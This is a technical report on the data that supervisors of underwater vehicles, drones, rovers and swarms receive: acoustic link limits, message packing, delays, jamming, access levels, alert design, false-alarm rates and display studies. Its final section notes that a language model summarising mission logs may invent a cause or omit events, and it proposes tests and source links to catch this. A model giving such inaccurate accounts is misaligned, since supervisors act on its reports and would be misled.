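Radio waves and light are rarely practical beyond tens of metres underwater because seawater absorbs them quickly, so submersibles communicate over longer distances by sound. Schneider (2013), in *Advances in Integrating Autonomy with Acoustic Communications for Intelligent Networks*, explains why sound carries data slowly. Water absorbs the higher frequencies, which leaves little bandwidth. Echoes from the surface and the seabed arrive as delayed copies that blur the signal, and the vehicle's movement shifts the signal's frequency.

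Suppose a submersible sends the status message below. The field sizes follow a rule for compact messages in *Unified Command and Control for Heterogeneous Marine Sensing Networks* (Schneider and Schmidt, 2010). A field that holds whole numbers from a minimum to a maximum takes log₂(max − min + 2) bits, rounded up. Adding 2 makes room for the lowest value and a code for "no data".

| Field | Illustrative range | Bits |
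|---|---|---|
| Position, east | 100 km in steps of 1 m | 17 |
| Position, north | 100 km in steps of 1 m | 17 |
| Depth | 0 to 1,000 m in steps of 1 m | 10 |
| Heading | 0 to 359 degrees | 9 |
| Speed | 0 to 3 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s | 5 |
| Battery | 0 to 100 per cent | 7 |
| Fault class | 15 classes | 4 |
| Current task | 63 tasks | 6 |
| Total | | 75 |

At 80 bits per second, this message takes just under a second to send. A 100-kilobyte sonar image, also an illustrative size, contains 800,000 bits and takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

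*The WHOI Micro-Modem* (Freitag, Grund and colleagues, 2005) describes an acoustic modem from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) that sends 80 bits per second by default. Its smallest ordinary packet holds 32 bytes, or 256 bits, so the 75-bit message would actually take 3.2 seconds to send and leave most of the packet empty. The modem also has a fast mode, nominally 300 to 5,000 bits per second, but it needs an extra processor to receive data in that mode. At sea, Schneider and Schmidt observed about 20 bits per second in the slow mode and 2,000 in the fast mode, in good conditions.

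| Rate | 32-byte packet | 100-kilobyte image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bit/s (slow mode, observed) | 12.8 seconds | 11.1 hours |
| 80 bit/s (slow mode, nominal) | 3.2 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 2,000 bit/s (fast mode, observed) | 0.13 seconds | 6.7 minutes |
| 5,000 bit/s (fast mode, nominal maximum) | 0.05 seconds | 2.7 minutes |

The fast mode can send an occasional image, but it is more sensitive to conditions. It worked at ranges up to 1.6 kilometres in water 100 metres deep, but during a mine-detection trial in about 20 metres of water, communications failed for tens of minutes at a time, especially at ranges beyond several hundred metres.

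Designers therefore have to ration the space in each packet. Schneider and Schmidt's status message fits 20 fields into 26 bytes, including position, speed, orientation and the state of the autonomy software. WHOI's *AUV Communications*, a teaching worksheet, describes a real 32-byte message that holds the vehicle's position, heading, depth, height above the seabed and current goal, with five bytes left for scientific readings. Heading gets one byte, enough for 256 directions about 1.4 degrees apart. The message has no field for battery charge or faults, so a supervisor with only this message could follow the vehicle's progress but would have no warning that its battery was failing.

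Conclusions drawn from sonar also fit easily within the link's capacity. In a 2005 demonstration described by Freitag and colleagues, submersibles ran three recognition algorithms on their sonar data and sent the operator each object's location and a score from 0 to 100 from each algorithm. A low score from any algorithm meant that the object was probably not a mine. The three scores need only 21 bits, which take about a quarter of a second to send at 80 bits per second. If a display reduces them to a plain red marker, that is because of how the display was designed, since the link could carry the scores.

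The sonar picture usually stays on board until someone recovers the vehicle, so the supervisor sees it late, or never if the vehicle is lost. Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues (2011) note in *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* that people rarely monitor the data in real time. A supervisor who can't wait might ask for a small part of the picture. A square of 100 by 100 pixels with 16 shades of grey contains 40,000 bits, which take a little over eight minutes to send at 80 bits per second and 20 seconds at 2,000. That may be enough to tell a cylinder from a boulder, though it leaves out most of the surrounding seabed.

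When a vehicle has more messages than the link can carry, some have to wait. In Schneider and Schmidt's system, each type of message has a priority that grows with time:

P = V × (time since the last message of this type) ÷ (time for which such a message stays useful)

V is the importance of the type, and the vehicle sends whichever type has the highest priority, P. Suppose it can send one message every ten seconds and always has a new sonar contact to report. Contacts have an importance of 10 and stay useful for 60 seconds, while status messages have an importance of 2 and stay useful for 100. After ten seconds, the next contact has a priority of 1.67. A status message takes 84 seconds to exceed that, so the vehicle sends one at 90 seconds, after eight contact reports. The rule guarantees that status messages are eventually sent, but the supervisor's information about the vehicle's condition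 is most out of date when the vehicle is finding the most contacts.

Drones have much faster links, but their cameras and radars produce far more data. In 2005, the National Research Council reported that command data required a few hundred kilobits per second, while the standard US military link for imagery carried between about 11 and 274 megabits per second. Some officers refused to accept imagery from drones because it could use up their ship's entire communications capacity.

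A fast link can also deliver more than people can look at. While preparing for the Iraq war, the aircraft carrier USS Truman received imagery at 4 megabits per second, or about 43 gigabytes a day. After four days the crew shut off the feed because the ship's few analysts couldn't keep up. At the time, the Navy was learning to store such imagery on shore and let ships retrieve the pictures they needed, which works for a supervisor who knows which pictures to request.

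### Planning from old data

Reports from underwater vehicles are often delayed as well as short. Ho and colleagues found that basic data from an autonomous submersible commonly arrive tens of seconds late. During a 30-second delay, a vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second covers 60 metres. Its supervisor can still judge whether it will reach a distant waypoint on time, but can't steer it around a rock.

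The delay is much longer for Mars rovers. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, and most of a rover's data come back through orbiters that pass overhead only a few times a day. The team on Earth therefore sends a plan for one or more Martian days and reads the results afterwards.

The team chooses which data must arrive first based on the decisions in the next plan. Before another drive, planners need to know where the last one ended, how far the rover is tilted and what the ground ahead looks like. Before they use the robotic arm, they need close images of the rock and evidence that the rover is standing firmly. These data take priority in the last orbiter pass before planning starts. Full-size scientific images can follow days later, because the rover keeps them in memory and can send small previews first. If the essential images don't arrive in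 that pass, the team can postpone the drive and schedule work that doesn't depend on the rover's exact position, such as measuring the atmosphere.

Better onboard navigation has reduced the data that supervisors need. NASA's Perseverance rover maps obstacles with its cameras as it drives and steers around them, so planners can send it across ground they haven't examined closely. Until recently, it still relied on people on Earth to correct its position estimate. The rover estimated how far it had moved by comparing successive images, and on a long drive small errors could add up to as much as 35 metres. People then had to match a panorama from the rover with pictures taken from orbit, which could take a day or more. In February 2026, NASA announced that Perseverance could do this matching itself in about two minutes and find its position to within about 25 centimetres. The panorama no longer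 has to reach Earth before the rover can continue, although the team would still want it if the result looked wrong.

A rover can usually stop and wait safely for instructions, but a submersible may drift with the current, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying. So supervisors of submersibles and fixed-wing drones need to decide in advance what the vehicle will do while it waits.

### Jamming and deliberate silence

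A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a link uses. Engineers can make a link harder to jam by spreading each bit over more time or more frequencies, but the link then carries fewer bits per second. According to National Research Council figures from 2005, the jam-resistant part of the US military satellite system carried at most about 1.5 megabits per second, compared with 24 for the fastest part. A supervisor may therefore lose live video during jamming but still receive the drone's position and status. The lost video can be recovered only if the drone records it and returns, so it can't be recovered from a drone that destroys itself in an attack.

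A vehicle may also leave a working link unused because a transmission can reveal where it is. Short messages reduce this risk. At 2,000 bits per second, sending a 32-byte packet exposes a submersible for about an eighth of a second, and sending a 100-kilobyte image exposes it for nearly seven minutes. Landreth and Pfau, two US naval officers writing about submersibles launched from submarines, expect occasional status updates at longer ranges instead of continuous or detailed data. However, they explicitly set aside the danger that an enemy might detect or intercept the signals, and a submersible under strict silence would not send even those updates.

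A submersible that must stay silent can still listen, so a submarine that is willing to make noise can send it a new order but will get no confirmation. The supervisor can't tell whether a silent vehicle has been wrecked until it misses a scheduled check-in, so the display should show when the next one is due. While silent, the vehicle can store its sensor data and send them once it reaches a safer place.

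### Who may receive the data

Data may reach one control station but not another because the second lacks permission or compatible equipment. NATO's standard for drone control systems, STANAG 4586, describes access in five levels of interoperability. According to FAS's *Interoperability Levels*, each level includes the ones below it. The last column below applies the levels to a person who wants a better look at a doubtful vehicle on the ground.

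| Level | Access that the level adds | What the person could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data from the drone, received indirectly | Study a report or picture that another unit has passed on |
| 2 | Payload data, received directly from the drone | Watch the camera picture, but leave someone else to point the camera |
| 3 | Control of the payload | Point the camera or zoom in |
| 4 | Control of the aircraft | Fly the drone to a better viewpoint |
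| 5 | Launch and recovery | Also launch the drone and bring it back |

The levels describe what a station can receive and control, not how autonomous the drone is or how well the person understands it. A summary catalogued by GlobalSpec lists monitoring of the aircraft itself at level 4. Someone at level 3 may therefore control the camera without seeing the fuel or engine readings, and be surprised when the drone turns for home.

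NATO's *STANAG 4586* (2012) assumes that, at levels 3 to 5, a unit other than the drone's owner is using the drone or its payload. It warns that compliance alone doesn't achieve full interoperability, because the standard doesn't cover operators' proficiency or the procedures for working together. That edition has messages for cameras, radar, communications relays and weapons, but would need an update for other payloads. In 2021 a newer document replaced NATO's *Standard Interfaces of Unmanned Aircraft (UA) Control System (UCS)* (2017), a technical volume from a later edition, so the detailed requirements may have changed.

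A person's access to data can also change during a mission. The U.S. Army has expanded its standard-based messages to include a more robust handover process, which allows one-to-many interactions. Someone who takes over a drone halfway through a flight gets its current data, but may know nothing about the last hour unless the previous unit passes on its recordings.

Secrecy rules can also restrict access. The National Research Council explains that military systems keep data of different security levels on separate networks because it is very hard to prove that one computer can block users from material above their clearance. A supervisor with a lower clearance might receive a target's position but not the image it came from. Someone with clearance can still check the image, or an authority can release it. Even permitted data can arrive too late. During the invasion of Iraq, units had to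 switch between incompatible communication systems, and several times pictures from a small Marine Corps drone reached headquarters too late to be useful.

### What designers hide

Some data reach the control station but do not appear on the screen. *UAS Interface, Selection, Training Technologies (U-ASISTT)* describes a US Navy control station for drones and submersibles in which "abstraction is the overarching design philosophy". The screen groups information by function and summarizes each group. More detail appears when the operator selects a summary or when a critical event occurs. The designers note that information can be available in a display but not accessible to the operator.

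Missing data are easiest to recover when they are already at the station. A "show sonar image" button may open a file in a second or start a transfer that takes hours, depending on where the image is. The button should show whether the image is on the ship, aboard the vehicle or never recorded, and how long it would take to fetch. Otherwise the supervisor may plan to check a contact before a deadline and find out too late that this is impossible.

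Designers can also show the figures without the conclusions operators need to draw from them. Fay, Roberts and Stanton point out in *Exploring Ecological Interface Design for Future ROV Capabilities* that maps for underwater vehicles typically show the vehicle's position and planned route. The operator has to work out the vehicle's range from its remaining fuel, and may not be able to see why it is taking that route. They suggest drawing the reachable area as a circle and marking features that explain the route, such as weak currents.

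The circle saves the operator a calculation, but it depends on an assumed speed and current. A vehicle that moves through the water at 2 metres per second and has two hours of energy left can travel 14.4 kilometres in still water, but only 10.8 kilometres against a current of 0.5 metres per second. A circle that ignores the current would include places the vehicle can't reach, and the operator would need the speed and current figures to notice. Fay and colleagues proposed the idea and left testing to future work.

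### Estimating where a silent vehicle is

Between contacts, a supervisor has the vehicle's last report, its plan and the time that has passed. Suppose a submersible reported at noon that it was heading east at 1.5 metres per second, with its position uncertain by 10 metres. By 12:20 it should be 1,800 metres further east. Three things could make this prediction wrong even if the vehicle is following its plan:

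- An error of 0.1 metres per second in its speed adds up to 120 metres.
- An error of 2 degrees in its heading puts it about 63 metres to one side.
- An unknown current of 0.2 metres per second carries it 240 metres.

If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, including the original 10 metres:

√(10² + 120² + 63² + 240²) ≈ 276 metres

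A display would badly mislead the supervisor if it kept the original 10-metre circle around the noon position or moved the circle along the route without enlarging it. The display should count the report's age from when the vehicle measured its position. If the message waited a minute before the vehicle sent it, ignoring that minute would lead the supervisor to underestimate the uncertainty.

The 276-metre figure also holds only if the vehicle is still following its plan. If it turned to avoid an obstacle just after noon, it could be anywhere within about 1,800 metres of its last reported position, or slightly further with the current. The supervisor needs the smaller area to predict where the vehicle will next make contact, and the larger one to decide whether it could have entered a shipping lane.

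Prediction can also reduce the amount of data sent over the link. If the vehicle and the receiver run the same model of the vehicle's motion, the vehicle has to send only the difference between its predicted and actual positions, which is small when it moves as expected. Schneider combined such a model with an efficient code for the difference, and compressed position data by more than 90 per cent compared with ordinary 32-bit numbers, to about three bits or fewer per coordinate on average.

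If contact doesn't return, the supervisor's best guide to what the vehicle is doing is the fallback behaviour the crew programmed before launch. A submersible might continue its survey for 30 minutes without contact, then go to a meeting point and surface. A supervisor who knows this can predict the change of course without receiving a message. Drury and colleagues included this "logic" among the things an operator must know.

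A supervisor can misjudge when the fallback will start, because the vehicle counts from the last message it received. Suppose the ship last heard from the submersible at noon, but the submersible last heard from the ship at 11:40. The submersible will start its fallback at 12:10, while a supervisor who counts from noon expects it to continue until 12:30. Acknowledgements help the supervisor work out when the ship's messages got through. But if an acknowledgement is missing, either the vehicle never received the message or its reply was lost.

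### When the reported position is wrong

All of these estimates start from a reported position, which may be false. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, the receiver usually stops producing a position or marks it as unreliable. The drone can switch to inertial navigation, which calculates its movement from measured accelerations and rotations, but the error grows with time. The supervisor should see that the position source has changed and that the uncertainty is increasing.

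Spoofing, the sending of false satellite signals, is hard to notice because the receiver may report a precise position with no warning. Suppose the signals shift a drone's apparent position east by 1 metre per second while the drone is flying north. The autopilot steers west to keep the apparent position on the planned line. After ten minutes the drone is 600 metres west of its route, but the map shows it on course. An uncertainty circle doesn't reveal the error, because it is centred on the false position.

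Submersibles can't receive satellite signals underwater, but one that takes a false starting position from a satellite receiver at the surface keeps that error when it dives. Ho and colleagues describe other ways to navigate, such as measuring speed from sound reflected off the seabed or calculating position from acoustic beacons. Speed measurements slow the growth of new errors, but only an independent position measurement can remove the starting error.

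To detect a false position, the supervisor or the software needs evidence from an independent source. For a drone, this could be a camera picture that doesn't match the map. For a submersible, the ship can send an acoustic signal, time the reply and calculate the distance. According to Freitag and colleagues, the WHOI modem's timing is precise enough to measure this distance to within about 20 centimetres, though errors in the assumed speed of sound can add to that. A single distance can show that a reported position is wrong but not where the vehicle actually is, because it could be anywhere at that distance from the ship.

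More usefully, WHOI's 32-byte message includes the times sound took to travel from the vehicle to each of two beacons and back. The ship can combine these times with the vehicle's depth and the beacons' positions to narrow the vehicle's location to two points, and the vehicle's recent track usually shows which is right. The two times occupy four bytes, so sending this raw navigation data takes less than half a second at 80 bits per second.

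## Turning data into alerts and summaries

A drone with 50 readings, each refreshed once a second, produces 3,000 numbers a minute. Software condenses them in several steps, any of which can remove a fact the supervisor later needs.

### From a temperature reading to an amber icon

Suppose a drone's engine has two temperature sensors, each taking ten readings a second. The software first filters the readings to smooth out electrical noise. If it averages the last ten seconds, a one-second jump of 40 degrees appears as a rise of only 4 degrees. That helps when the jump was noise, but it also hides a brief real event. The average also lags behind the true temperature, by about 5 degrees when the engine is heating up by 1 degree a second.

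Next, the software compares the smoothed temperature with a threshold, say 110 degrees. This comparison discards the trend, so an engine that has climbed from 90 to 108 degrees in nine minutes counts as normal, just like one that has run at 108 degrees all day.

The software then combines the result with other sources. If one sensor reads 118 degrees and the other 96, a rule that requires both to exceed the threshold produces no alert. A rule that requires only one produces the same alert as if both had read 118. Under either rule, the supervisor doesn't learn that the sensors disagree by 22 degrees, which may mean one has failed. The software may also merge temperature, oil pressure and vibration into a single "engine" status. Any of the three can then turn the status amber, and the supervisor can't tell which one did.

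After that, the software ranks the alert against those from other vehicles, usually by severity. If the screen has room for five alerts, the sixth is off the screen. A list sorted by severity also doesn't show how old each alert is unless the designers add a time, and the engine may have cooled down or stopped since the alert was issued.

An amber icon usually also leaves out how uncertain the software's estimate is. For example, the software may have estimated that the engine would fail in 5 to 40 minutes. If the flight home takes 15 minutes, the supervisor needs that range to choose between flying home and landing in the nearest field.

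If the drone sends only "engine amber", the control station cannot recover the trend, but the drone can add some context to the alert in 27 bits. Under the packing rule for compact messages, a change of up to 50 degrees either way in the last five minutes takes 7 bits, an age of up to 600 seconds takes 10, a difference of up to 60 degrees between the sensors takes 6, and one of 15 causes takes 4. Even an acoustic modem at 80 bits per second can send all of this in about a third of a second.

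### The Reaper's altitude alert

Reaper pilots receive an alert when the aircraft is "not close to assigned altitude". Cook and Smallman describe two causes that require different responses. In "speed preference mode", the aircraft temporarily disregards its altitude and later corrects itself. The alert can also appear because the speed lever in the ground control station is not fully forward, a position that saves fuel, and then the aircraft won't correct itself.

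The pilot has to check several other pieces of information on separate displays to find out which cause applies. Cook and Smallman point out that the system already has the information needed to interpret and prioritise alerts but doesn't use it that way.

Software could use the mode and the lever position to produce two different alerts, such as "speed mode, correcting" and "speed lever back, action needed". It should also check that the aircraft is returning to its altitude, because an aircraft in speed preference mode may also be losing engine power. A label based on the mode alone would make the deviation look harmless.

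An alert that prompts an unnecessary check may take a crew with one aircraft only 30 seconds to deal with. If one supervisor has six aircraft and each produces the alert four times an hour, the checks take 12 minutes of every hour. Cook and Smallman warn that anomaly detectors could increase future supervisors' workload, because the number of detected anomalies will probably grow with the number of vehicles and missions.

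### Why accurate detectors can produce mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when faults are rare. Suppose a detector makes 10,000 engine checks, and the engine is faulty in 1 per cent of them. If the detector catches 95 per cent of the faults and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the checks on healthy engines, it will produce 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones.

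- In the 100 checks with a fault, it gives 95 alerts.
- In the 9,900 checks without a fault, it gives 495 alerts.

Only 95 of the 590 alerts are real, or about 16 per cent. The general formula is:

share of real alerts = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of checks with a fault, d is the proportion of faults detected and f is the false-alarm rate. The share is low because healthy checks outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

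The absence of an alert is much more reliable. Of the 9,410 checks without one, only 5 involve a fault, or about 1 in 1,900. A supervisor can reasonably accept the summary while the icon is green and ask for the underlying data when the icon turns amber.

That policy works less well when the thing to be detected is common. Suppose 20 per cent of the objects on a stretch of seabed are mines, and a sonar detector has the same error rates. About 83 per cent of its alerts are now real, but 1 in 77 of the objects it leaves unmarked is a mine. Someone about to send a ship through would also want to see the sonar images of the unmarked objects.

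Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more faults. The table below gives the results of 10,000 checks, 100 of them with a fault. It assumes that healthy engines average 94 degrees and faulty ones 127, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The thresholds are rounded.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alarms | Missed faults | Share of alerts that are real |
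|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 degrees | 10% | 98 | 990 | 2 | 9% |
| 110 degrees | 5% | 95 | 495 | 5 | 16% |
| 117 degrees | 1% | 83 | 99 | 17 | 46% |
| 125 degrees | 0.1% | 58 | 10 | 42 | 85% |

Raising the threshold from 110 to 117 degrees removes four-fifths of the false alarms, but the detector misses 12 more faults in every 100. The better choice depends on how long a false alarm occupies the supervisor and how much damage a missed fault does. If the software checks six vehicles once a minute, the lower threshold produces about 21 alerts an hour and the higher one about 7. At two minutes per alert, the supervisor would spend 42 minutes of each hour handling alerts with the lower threshold and 13 with the higher one.

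Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two high readings in a row. If the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, the detector would still catch about 90 per cent of faults, and 78 per cent of alerts would be real. But errors often repeat. A sensor that reads 20 degrees too high will probably do so again a second later, and a hot day warms every engine in the fleet. A different kind of measurement, such as oil pressure, is better for confirming an alert, because whatever caused a false temperature alarm is less likely to affect it.

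### Status lists, layers and trends

Software can decide correctly that something is wrong and still present it badly. The main ways of condensing data for a supervisor keep different things:

| Display | What the supervisor sees at once | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Status list | Which vehicles have a problem and how serious it is | The trend, the cause and the effect on the mission |
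| Trend display | Whether a reading is moving towards its limit | Whether crossing the limit would affect the mission |
| Ecological interface | What the vehicle can still do within its physical and mission limits | Errors in the calculations behind those limits |
| Outline or icon for a group | Where the group is or what most of it is doing | A single stray or failing vehicle |

A status list is quick to scan, but designers often put the details in layers underneath. Frost, Ruff and Behymer's *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle Tasks* describes the Task Manager, a display that helped several operators coordinate by summarising each task's priority, how recent it was, who had it and whether it was complete. The researchers' evaluation found that operators needed important details about the vehicles' tasks at the top level, without having to "drill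 down" into each task. The redesign kept every function but changed how the information appeared. The researchers left its evaluation to future work, so they haven't shown that it improves awareness.

A fact's layer should depend partly on how often operators use it. If a detail takes six seconds to open and a supervisor needs it 40 times an hour, the supervisor spends four minutes of that hour opening it. A detail that the supervisor needs once per mission can stay in a menu. Cook and Smallman's trainers divided the details of an anomaly in much the same way.

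Layers also make comparisons harder. Kilgore and Voshell (2014) explain in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems* that a supervisor who wants to know why software sent a distant drone to a target may have to open each drone's details in turn and remember its speed and sensors. They suggest showing these differences on the map. In their design, the size of a drone's icon depends on how soon the drone could reach the target, and the icon's opacity depends on how well the drone's sensors suit the task. The supervisor can then compare all the drones at a glance.

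A trend display shows how a reading is changing over time, which a threshold alert leaves out. Kilgore and Voshell give the example of an engine whose temperature is 280 degrees but "RISING RAPIDLY". They also recommend showing each reading against its expected value, normal range and critical limits. Cook and Smallman's early prototypes also use trends, so that supervisors can act before a reading sets off an alert.

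Trend displays still require choices about scale and which readings to emphasize. A rise of 2 degrees a minute looks almost flat on a ten-minute graph that runs from 0 to 500 degrees, but steep on one that runs from 100 to 120. Eight vehicles with five readings each would need 40 graphs. If software selects which graphs to enlarge, the supervisor again depends on the software's ranking.

### Ecological interfaces

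An ecological interface shows a vehicle's physical and mission limits, so a person can see what the vehicle can still do without having to calculate it. Designers usually start from an abstraction hierarchy like the one used for the German cockpit display.

Kilgore and Voshell's fuel display, for example, represents the tank as a row of squares. Shading shows how much fuel each remaining leg will use, and a red line marks the minimum reserve. Suppose a drone has 14 kilograms left in a 20-kilogram tank, needs 9 for the rest of its mission and must land with at least 3. It has 2 kilograms to spare. If the supervisor adds a task that takes 4 kilograms, the display shows the planned fuel use passing the red line. A status list might show only "fuel 70%", which wouldn't reveal the shortfall. With the fuel display, the supervisor can also try a different speed or altitude and see whether the drone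 saves enough.

The same designers make an alert's prominence depend on the mission. When a drone will fly out of range of its emergency landing site, a thin line across the route marks where the supervisor must confirm another site. The line grows as the drone approaches, and a recommended site appears beside it. Kilgore and Voshell also noticed that operators used Post-it notes to remember tasks, such as checking the fuel when a drone was five minutes outside its search area. A note with a clock time becomes wrong if a headwind delays the drone. Their display lets the operator attach the reminder to the event instead, so it moves when the schedule changes.

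*Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning* (Linegang, Stoner and colleagues, 2006) describes a map for the US Navy that condenses threats in a similar way. A blue boundary surrounds areas where an enemy could detect the vehicle, and a red one surrounds areas where the vehicle could be lost. The red boundary combines enemy weapons, bad weather and the vehicle's remaining range. A supervisor can also view these factors separately, which is important because each calls for a different response. A supervisor might wait for a storm to pass, but waiting would make a fuel shortage worse.

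Linegang and colleagues argue that showing only what human experts consider relevant can make disagreements with planning software harder to understand. The software may be programmed to save fuel, for instance, while the supervisor cares more about keeping the vehicle hidden. If the display leaves out fuel because experts rarely ask about it, the supervisor can't see why the software chose an exposed route.

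When Linegang and colleagues showed the design to experts, some groups praised features that others criticised. Experts who knew the Navy's new planning software were generally positive, while those who knew it less well also objected to some of the underlying ideas, such as grouping information they normally saw separately. The researchers had predicted harsher criticism of features that reflected the software's goals, and proposed to withhold judgement on them. That may be sensible for an unfamiliar design, but it means that expert opinion can hardly count against the design.

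A performance test would be more informative, but neither group had published one with its design. Kilgore and Voshell were still preparing a formal evaluation. A test should include cases where the calculations are wrong, because an error in the assumed fuel consumption would put the planned use on the wrong side of the red line, and the display would look just as convincing.

### One icon for two hundred drones

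When a group is very large, designers may stop showing individual vehicles. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared a display that showed every drone with one that showed only groups. With each display, one person supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones over a city. Each group had to find the most valuable target within 500 metres, move there and repeat. The drones explored and "voted" for targets, and the person could tell a group to investigate, abandon or choose a target.

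The individual display had 800 moving symbols, whose colours showed whether each drone was still exploring or had committed to a target. The collective display replaced each group with one icon divided into four parts, and each part grew brighter as more drones entered the corresponding state. Both displays had pop-up windows with exact figures. During the task, the experimenters asked participants 12 questions about what was happening and what would happen next. The analysis covers 28 people for each display.

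| Average result | Individual display | Collective display |
|---|---|---|
| All questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| Questions about perceiving information | 59% | 92% |
| Questions about understanding it | 72% | 88% |
| Questions about anticipating events | 65% | 90% |
| Decisions in which the group chose the best target | 75% | 88% |
| Time per decision | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

Without a person, the simulated groups chose the best target about 74 per cent of the time. People using the individual display therefore made the groups faster but hardly more accurate, while people using the collective display improved both speed and accuracy. The average value of the chosen targets didn't differ significantly between the displays (90 and 92 out of 100), so many of the wrong choices must have been nearly as good as the best targets.

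The comparison has a serious weakness because the two displays came from separate studies at different universities, with different software and screens. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to a display, so some of the difference could come from the participants or the equipment. The sample questions that Roundtree and colleagues give are also about groups and targets, such as which group has majority support for a target. They don't test whether a person would notice one drone drifting away, which a group icon can't show.

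The collective display also had drawbacks. People who used it reported more mental demand, told groups to abandon the best target more often, and kept more pop-up windows open. Sixteen of the 24 questions in the question sets relied on information in those windows, so the good results are evidence for a summary with figures readily available, not for the icons alone.

Some people repeated an "abandon" command that had already worked. A few drones had become separated from their group, never received the command and kept exploring the abandoned target, so the target's reported support stayed above zero. Roundtree and colleagues suggest reporting zero support as soon as the person issues the command, because people expect to see that. This would probably reduce repeated commands, but it would also remove the only sign in the summary that some drones were lost. A message such as "Abandoned;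 3 drones out of contact" would confirm the command and still report the lost drones.

Researchers from the same laboratory later redesigned the icons in *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations* (Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams, 2024). They added a bar that showed how close each group was to a decision, a red cross over abandoned sites and a preview of each command's likely effect. Each of the 25 participants used two versions, a simple one and one with more detailed predictions. With the original collective display, about 44 per cent of the abandoned sites had been the best available. The figure fell to 7 per cent with the simple version and 13 per cent with the more detailed one. People also opened far fewer pop-up windows for the sites.

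The groups chose the best site in 89 per cent of decisions with the simple version and 90 per cent with the detailed one, compared with 88 per cent before. But people answered only about 64 per cent of the questions correctly, down from 90. Bhagat Smith and colleagues had made both the decisions and the questions harder, so the drop doesn't show that the new displays reduced awareness, and the small rise in correct choices doesn't measure how much they helped. The direct comparison between the two new versions is more reliable, and it found that showing more prediction made no significant difference to how often the groups chose the best site.

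Group displays help more with some tasks than others. In their review of earlier research, Roundtree and colleagues cite an experiment in which people guided a swarm to a place or around a forbidden area, and did worse with abstract displays than with displays that showed every robot. This is plausible because the centre of a swarm can pass safely while a robot at its edge enters the forbidden area.

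#### When the link is slow or late

A group summary is easier to justify when the link is too slow to send every robot's position. If a swarm has 50 robots and each position takes 34 bits, all the positions take 1,700 bits, or about 21 seconds at 80 bits per second. An ellipse around the swarm needs a centre, two radii and an angle, which fit into about 62 bits and take less than a second to send.

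In *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues (2012) tested how much information people need to direct a robot swarm when bandwidth is limited. Participants directed a simulated swarm to search for targets at low, medium and high bandwidth. They performed poorly at low bandwidth but well at the other two levels. At medium bandwidth, the system condensed the robots' data into information about the whole swarm, and participants could therefore do this search task well without data on every robot.

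The right outline for a swarm depends on what could go wrong. If one of 50 robots strays 500 metres, the swarm's average position moves by only 10 metres, and an ellipse based on the robots' average spread might exclude the stray. An outline drawn around the outermost robots would include it, but also a large area with no robots. A count of robots outside the main group would add only a few bits, and the supervisor could use it to decide when to request individual positions.

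Delay requires a different remedy. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) found that delay made a swarm harder to control, but a display that predicted the robots' movements helped remove the effect. According to Roundtree and colleagues, the display showed where each robot would be 20 seconds later, and people who used it with the delay performed as well as people with no delay. The swarm was simulated and followed known rules, and predictions would be less reliable for robots pushed around by wind or currents.

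### Combining information in submarine control rooms

Combining sources can also give people more information. In *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, Drury, Richer and colleagues added stored terrain data to a drone's live video. Participants used both versions and related the drone's position to points on the ground more accurately with the terrain data than with video alone.

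The larger experiments on this question concern crewed submarines. *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control* describes a control room simulation that Michailovs, Pond and colleagues ran for Australia's defence science organisation. People in the control room work together to locate nearby ships. For example, sonar operators detect and classify contacts, and others estimate each contact's range, course and speed.

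With low integration, information stayed on the console that produced it. The people estimating a ship's course couldn't see the sonar bearing on their own screens and had to ask for it. With high integration, each console showed the information its operator needed, regardless of who or what had produced it.

The first study used 16 teams of six novices and one team of six experts. The researchers scored each team's picture by how far its contacts were from their true positions, penalising delay and giving more weight to important contacts, such as a nearby warship. High integration helped people maintain situation awareness and build a more accurate picture with less mental effort.

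The second study, with 16 teams of five novices, gave people more to do and changed the designs. It confirmed the benefits for situation awareness and one workload rating, but not for the other subjective workload ratings, and it did not reproduce some of the effects on team performance. Because the designs and the workload both changed, it is unclear which caused the difference between the two studies.

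These results support putting relevant source data where people need them, but the evidence is indirect for unmanned vehicles because the people studied sat in one room and could question each other. Michailovs and colleagues suggested that having to ask for information aloud may help a crew, because everyone hears about important contacts and conflicting data. A supervisor working alone can't hear about conflicts this way, so the software has to flag them.

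### Summaries written by language models

None of these experiments tested summaries written by a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. A language model could turn an hour of vehicle logs into a paragraph, but it may invent the cause of an event. A simple threshold can't make that error, although it may hide a cause. Suppose a log records a low battery at 14:02 and a drone turning for home at 14:03. The model might write that the drone turned back because of its battery, when it had lost its radio link. A supervisor who believes this may send a second drone with a full battery to the same place, where it will lose its link too.

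A useful test of summaries would count omissions and false statements as well as the time saved. Researchers could put known events into mission logs, give some supervisors the summary and others the ordinary displays, and compare what each group noticed. Even a low omission rate can matter over a shift. If a model has a 98 per cent chance of including each important event, and omissions are independent, its summary of a shift with 20 such events has about a 67 per cent chance of including them all.

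Designers could link each sentence of a language model's summary to the log entries behind it, so that a supervisor can check a claim about the battery, for example. The links wouldn't reveal events that the summary omitted, so the supervisor would also need a list of alerts that doesn't pass through the model.

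## Showing a plan, its reasons and its uncertainty

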